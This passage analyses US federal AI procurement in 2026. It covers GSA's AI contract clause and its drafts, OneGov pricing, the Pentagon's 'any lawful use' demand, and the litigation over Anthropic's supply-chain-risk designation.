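| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles; DEI named as a dogma | Contractor must "ensure" compliance; DEI not named | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
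| Foreign and open models | All foreign AI components banned | Preference for American LLMs; some foreign components allowed | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models |
| Flow-down | Main contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Only subcontractors that handle government data |
| Scope | AI supplied or used under schedule contracts | LLMs that process government data under any GSA contract | LLMs the government buys, including office tools |

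GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used nearly the same wording that the Pentagon was demanding from AI companies. It would have let the government use a model for any lawful purpose and barred the model from refusing a request because of its vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require vendors to retrain a model, so it presumably expected them to remove filters and instructions around it. Three months earlier, OMB had told agencies to collect vendors' acceptable use policies, which GSA's draft would have overridden wherever they were stricter than the law.

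Lawyers quickly saw problems with the draft. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) described it as part of a wider push to influence how companies design and deploy AI. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* pointed out that a model often refuses to answer because its developer has found that the model is unreliable on that subject. Removing those refusals could therefore breach the draft's own truthfulness requirement.

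After heavy criticism from industry, GSA extended the comment period by two weeks, to 3 April. The June draft dropped both the lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors that had commented on the first draft, welcomed the narrower licence.

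Neither term seems to have come back. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (K. Sophie Will, FedScoop, 2026) describes the main changes after June and does not mention the lawful-use wording returning. The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But without the broad licence, it no longer obliges a vendor to permit every lawful use.

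GSA first tightened its neutrality requirement. Its June draft removed the words "commercial efforts", a change that would have made contractors responsible for the result regardless of their effort. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Four civil society groups also objected, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

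The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" and omits the ban on building in partisan judgments. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the changes and thought they showed how unworkable the requirement was, though the executive order limited how far GSA could go. Under the clause, the government can still request documents about the principles and test for "unsolicited ideological content".

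GSA narrowed the flow-down duty because the June draft would have applied to developers that might not know their model was part of a federal contract. PSC called this unworkable for companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA broadly adopted that rule.

Open-model developers got only part of what they wanted. A main contractor need not pass on the foreign-control terms for a fully open model, meaning one whose weights, code and training data are all public. This exception does not cover models for which only the weights are public.

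GSA narrowed the clause's scope by excluding AI that contractors use internally, but widened it to cover document and productivity tools that handle government data and have an LLM as a material feature. The June draft had exempted LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors.

### How much of the final clause concerns safety

Under the clause's most direct safety duty, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases biased output or makes its answers less truthful. Agencies may also run their own automated tests, including safety tests, and suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

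These powers are useful to a customer, but they do not require a model to be safe. A developer could weaken the safeguards on a model for all its users, notify its federal customers within a week and still comply with the notice duty. The terms give agencies the right to test a model but do not require them to use it, and they set no score that a model must reach. Earlier studies of purchasing often found that agencies lacked the staff to evaluate AI, and such agencies gain little from the right alone.

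Much more of the clause protects data. Companies that provide hosting, support or security may see government data only as far as the contract requires. The clause also covers records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does. A long series of searches about one company, for example, might show that an agency was investigating it. GSA's definition of these records resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at a listening session in July. Both earlier drafts barred vendors from using government data to train or improve their models and required them to delete the data when the contract ended. The final text also requires contractors to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

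Other terms serve industrial or political aims. The foreign-control rules favour American suppliers, although they may also reduce the risk of tampering. The accuracy duty is harder to classify, because a model that admits uncertainty is safer to rely on, but the wording comes from an order against "woke AI". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the final version still left some room for political pressure on vendors, though less than the drafts.

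### Entry into the schedule contracts

From 19 October the clause applied to new GSA contracts, and contracting officers could add it to existing ones. The larger step was to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main set of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA planned to do this on 6 November 2026, in an update called Refresh 34, according to the Wiley alert. It had missed earlier planned dates, having first proposed the clause with Refresh 31 and then deferred it to Refresh 32.

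The clause also lacks a permanent legal basis. GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, and can rescind the deviation in the meantime.

### OneGov prices and bargaining power

GSA's bargaining position depends partly on what AI companies earn from federal sales. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates discounts that every agency can use, and the first AI deals cost almost nothing. xAI charged $0.42 per agency for 18 months, and OpenAI had a $1 deal. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Google's price in October 2026 was $0.47 per agency, on an offer due to expire on 15 November.

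At those prices, a company that rejected the government's terms would have lost almost no revenue from the deal itself. The companies presumably wanted agencies to adopt their products and pay more later. That gave GSA some leverage at the start, when it could still decide which products officials would get used to. But its AI clause took effect more than a year after xAI signed. By then, Wilkinson writes, agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

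The newer deals charge by usage. OpenAI switched to this pricing in September 2026, and on 27 October GSA announced that Anthropic would replace its $1-per-user offer with 40 percent off its usage prices, with no minimum purchase. Vendors now have more revenue to lose if an agency leaves, but the agency also has more work that depends on the product. Anthropic expanded its civilian business eight days after the clause took effect, while still fighting the Pentagon in court, so the final terms, which were much easier to accept than the March draft, evidently did not deter it.

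The drafting history shows that vendors also had bargaining power. Palantir failed to get the clause withdrawn, but GSA dropped or softened most of the terms that companies disliked. It kept the seven-day notice from the first draft through both revisions.

### One model, several buyers

California issued its own executive order on AI purchasing in 2026, so a company that sells to both governments may have to meet two sets of requirements. It could build one product that meets both, as advocates of purchasing rules hope, or configure a separate version for each.

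The federal terms seem to encourage separate editions. M-26-04 lets agencies ask what a vendor has changed to comply with any other government's rules, which would include a state's. The June draft of the GSA clause also required contractors to report such changes within 30 days of winning a contract. A vendor worried about how federal officials would react could keep the changes it made for California out of its federal edition.

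A vendor can usually create a separate edition much more cheaply by changing the standing instructions, filters or reference documents than by training a separate model. Anthropic and Google already sell Claude for Government and Gemini for Government, and Hickok complains that the public cannot see what these versions contain. GSA's March draft provided for tests of a system "as deployed and configured for government users", which would not necessarily show how the same model behaved for other users.

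A shared norm is more likely when buyers want the same documents, since one model card can serve every customer, or when they require training changes that would be expensive to make twice. The GSA clause mentions training, but it requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, which most developers would say they already make.

The federal government has not settled on one standard even for its own purchases. The Energy Department requires neutral default answers and a yearly check, GSA asks for reasonable efforts, and the Pentagon lets its components adapt their terms. A vendor that sells to all three might find it simplest to meet Energy's terms for all of them, but it could do that in a government edition without changing its public product.

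## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term and the exclusion of Anthropic

GSA dropped its lawful-use wording after companies objected in public comments. The Pentagon put its own version in an internal memo and negotiated it with one company at a time. Other model developers accepted the term, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded its products.

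### The agreement and the new term

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year other transaction (OT) agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

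Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

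Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general on 9 January 2026, when he told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that he also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She thinks this wording covers technical safeguards, such as a model's refusals, as well as contract terms.

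On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

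Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March, 53 days after his memo.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military operates. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, defended the Pentagon's position. He argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

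Under Secretary Emil Michael added a security argument in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that a new version might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He gave several reasons for distrusting the company:

- It had insisted on restrictions beyond those in the law.
- It wanted a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had said officials would need to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits.
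- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified this as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
- It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during private negotiations.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If he was right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have met his concern. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.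 Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Anthropic responded to the sabotage argument by saying that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users type. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

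Michael's objection to real-time calls seems to be his strongest, since a commander in combat can't realistically wait for a vendor to decide. But it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to treat Anthropic as a saboteur. His worry about hidden changes in future versions applies to every developer, and the government's lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier inherently than any other "black box" model.

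### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal negotiated over a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed". The published terms, which Tillipman analyses, permit "any lawful use" and refer to existing rules on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement. OpenAI says the contract ties these limits to the rules "as they exist today". It has not published the full text, so outsiders cannot check what happens if the government changes a rule.

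Users boycotted OpenAI, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 2 March Altman announced amendments. The new text prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

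Tillipman doubts the amended wording prohibits much. The reference to applicable laws leaves the government to decide what those laws allow, and the word "intentionally" may exempt information the model produces as a by-product. For example, an analyst might ask a model to map a foreign group's contacts and receive detailed profiles of several Americans. The government could say it never intended to monitor them.

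OpenAI also relies on its "safety stack". It says the model runs only in the cloud, that OpenAI controls access and monitoring, and that staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI can also run and update classifiers, programs that detect prohibited uses. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because software can block a use before it happens.

On paper, the safety stack gives OpenAI more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had, although Michael's case against Anthropic depended on the danger of such interruptions. It is unclear whether the safety stack or the "any lawful use" term would prevail if they conflicted. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would want the safeguard removed. Altman told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least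 one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

### Why a vendor's remedies come late

Tillipman calls this way of setting rules "regulation by contract". Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets. Tillipman's analysis of remedies suggests that even explicit prohibitions would have been hard to enforce.

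An agency might use a vendor's model for surveillance that their contract forbids. The vendor would have difficulty detecting this if it could not see the agency's prompts, and the agency could decide that the use is lawful and continue. Under an ordinary FAR contract, the vendor must usually keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. That process can take months or years, and the remedy if the vendor wins is usually money.

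That Act does not cover OTs, so a vendor with an OT has only the remedies it negotiated. A developer whose model reaches the government through a contractor may have to rely on its separate commercial agreement with that contractor. Claude, for example, reached classified networks through a platform run by the contractor Palantir.

The vendor may be able to end the agreement, but that does not undo what the agency has already done, and the vendor may not even get the model back. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

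### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
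| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the § 3252 designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising the government, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

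The government's own conduct counted against it. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. She made the injunction permanent, according to Gellis and Masnick (2026).

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act, so it remained in force throughout. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld it in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" in the definition to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A supplier could therefore be a risk without any bad motive, because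 the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote off switch. But Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as reasoning that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". They also held that Hegseth could exclude Claude completely without first examining every possible use. In their view, his failure to give advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic had since objected and he had rejected its objections.

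On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without losing any Pentagon business, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deceptive acts meant to subvert a product, not restrictions that a company openly writes into its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's terms and risking designation. She took no position on the free speech claim.

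The rulings contradict each other less than their results suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The judges did disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial dealings, which are harder to explain as a simple contract dispute.

Henderson's warning matters most for purchasing because the majority's definition could cover almost any AI vendor whose limits the Pentagon dislikes. Every developer controls its model through training, and most prohibit some uses. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, draws a similar conclusion.

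On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the statute's legislative history supports a narrower reading. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open then.

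### The contract and the cost of exclusion

The $200 million agreement gave the Pentagon little leverage by itself. Spread over two years, the ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, so the agreement was worth at most 0.15 percent of that quarter's revenue. The company was smaller when it refused the term. Growth rates in the same report imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, which puts the share at roughly 0.5 percent.

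Anthropic stood to lose far more from exclusion than the agreement's $200 million ceiling. It told the California court that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

The loss could be so large because many companies that use Claude also sell to the government. A contractor could try to keep Claude out of its military work, but it might find it easier to drop Claude entirely. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping it, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration.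 Advocates of purchasing rules hope that safety requirements will spread in the same way.

The estimate was Anthropic's own, and the worst case did not happen. Lin's injunction suspended the broadest measures within a month. The government also retreated from Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* described as having no legal effect. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly. But another company deciding whether to refuse a term could not rely on a court to act that fast.

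### Removing limits and adding safeguards

The government can evidently use its purchasing power to remove safety limits at least as quickly as to add requirements. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during negotiations, and OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" within days. By comparison, OMB's first AI memo took 150 days, and GSA's clause took 227 days from first draft to final text. A vendor can remove a contractual limit by deleting a sentence, while a new safety requirement needs a standard, a test and someone to check the result.

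Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits, but they stopped constraining the Pentagon because it could buy from competitors instead. GSA dropped similar wording after public comment, whereas the Pentagon issued its memo without a public comment period.

The Pentagon could also use its purchasing to have safeguards built into a system's design, which would avoid remedies that come too late. It already tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it. At that stage it could require, for instance, that targeting software wait for a person to confirm a strike before releasing a weapon, or that an intelligence tool record every search about an American. The software would apply the rule at the moment of use, and inspectors could check the records later. The military would control these safeguards, so no vendor would hold the veto that Hegseth objected to.

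However, a department that orders a safeguard can also cancel it. Hegseth wrote in his memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (a model not doing what people intend). A Pentagon with those priorities is unlikely to demand a confirmation step that delays its operations.

### Whether Congress should decide

Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions. A contract can change within days, as OpenAI's did. A statute would apply to every vendor, so a developer could not win business by offering fewer limits than its competitors. It would also bind the Pentagon regardless of which model it bought. The next administration could not repeal it by memo.

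The usual objection to relying on Congress is that it is too slow, and its record on AI supports that. Another is that military decisions belong to the executive. The majority in the September ruling wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But Hegseth was using a power that Congress granted in 2018, and Congress can narrow it. Thayer's argument that accountable officials should set the terms of war applies at least as well to elected legislators as to a contracting office.

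A statute seems a better way than contracts to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons, because "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. Congress could also amend the 2018 act to require hostile intent, which Henderson thinks the act already requires. The Pentagon could still decline to buy from a vendor that refused a term, but it could no longer use the act to exclude the vendor merely for refusing.
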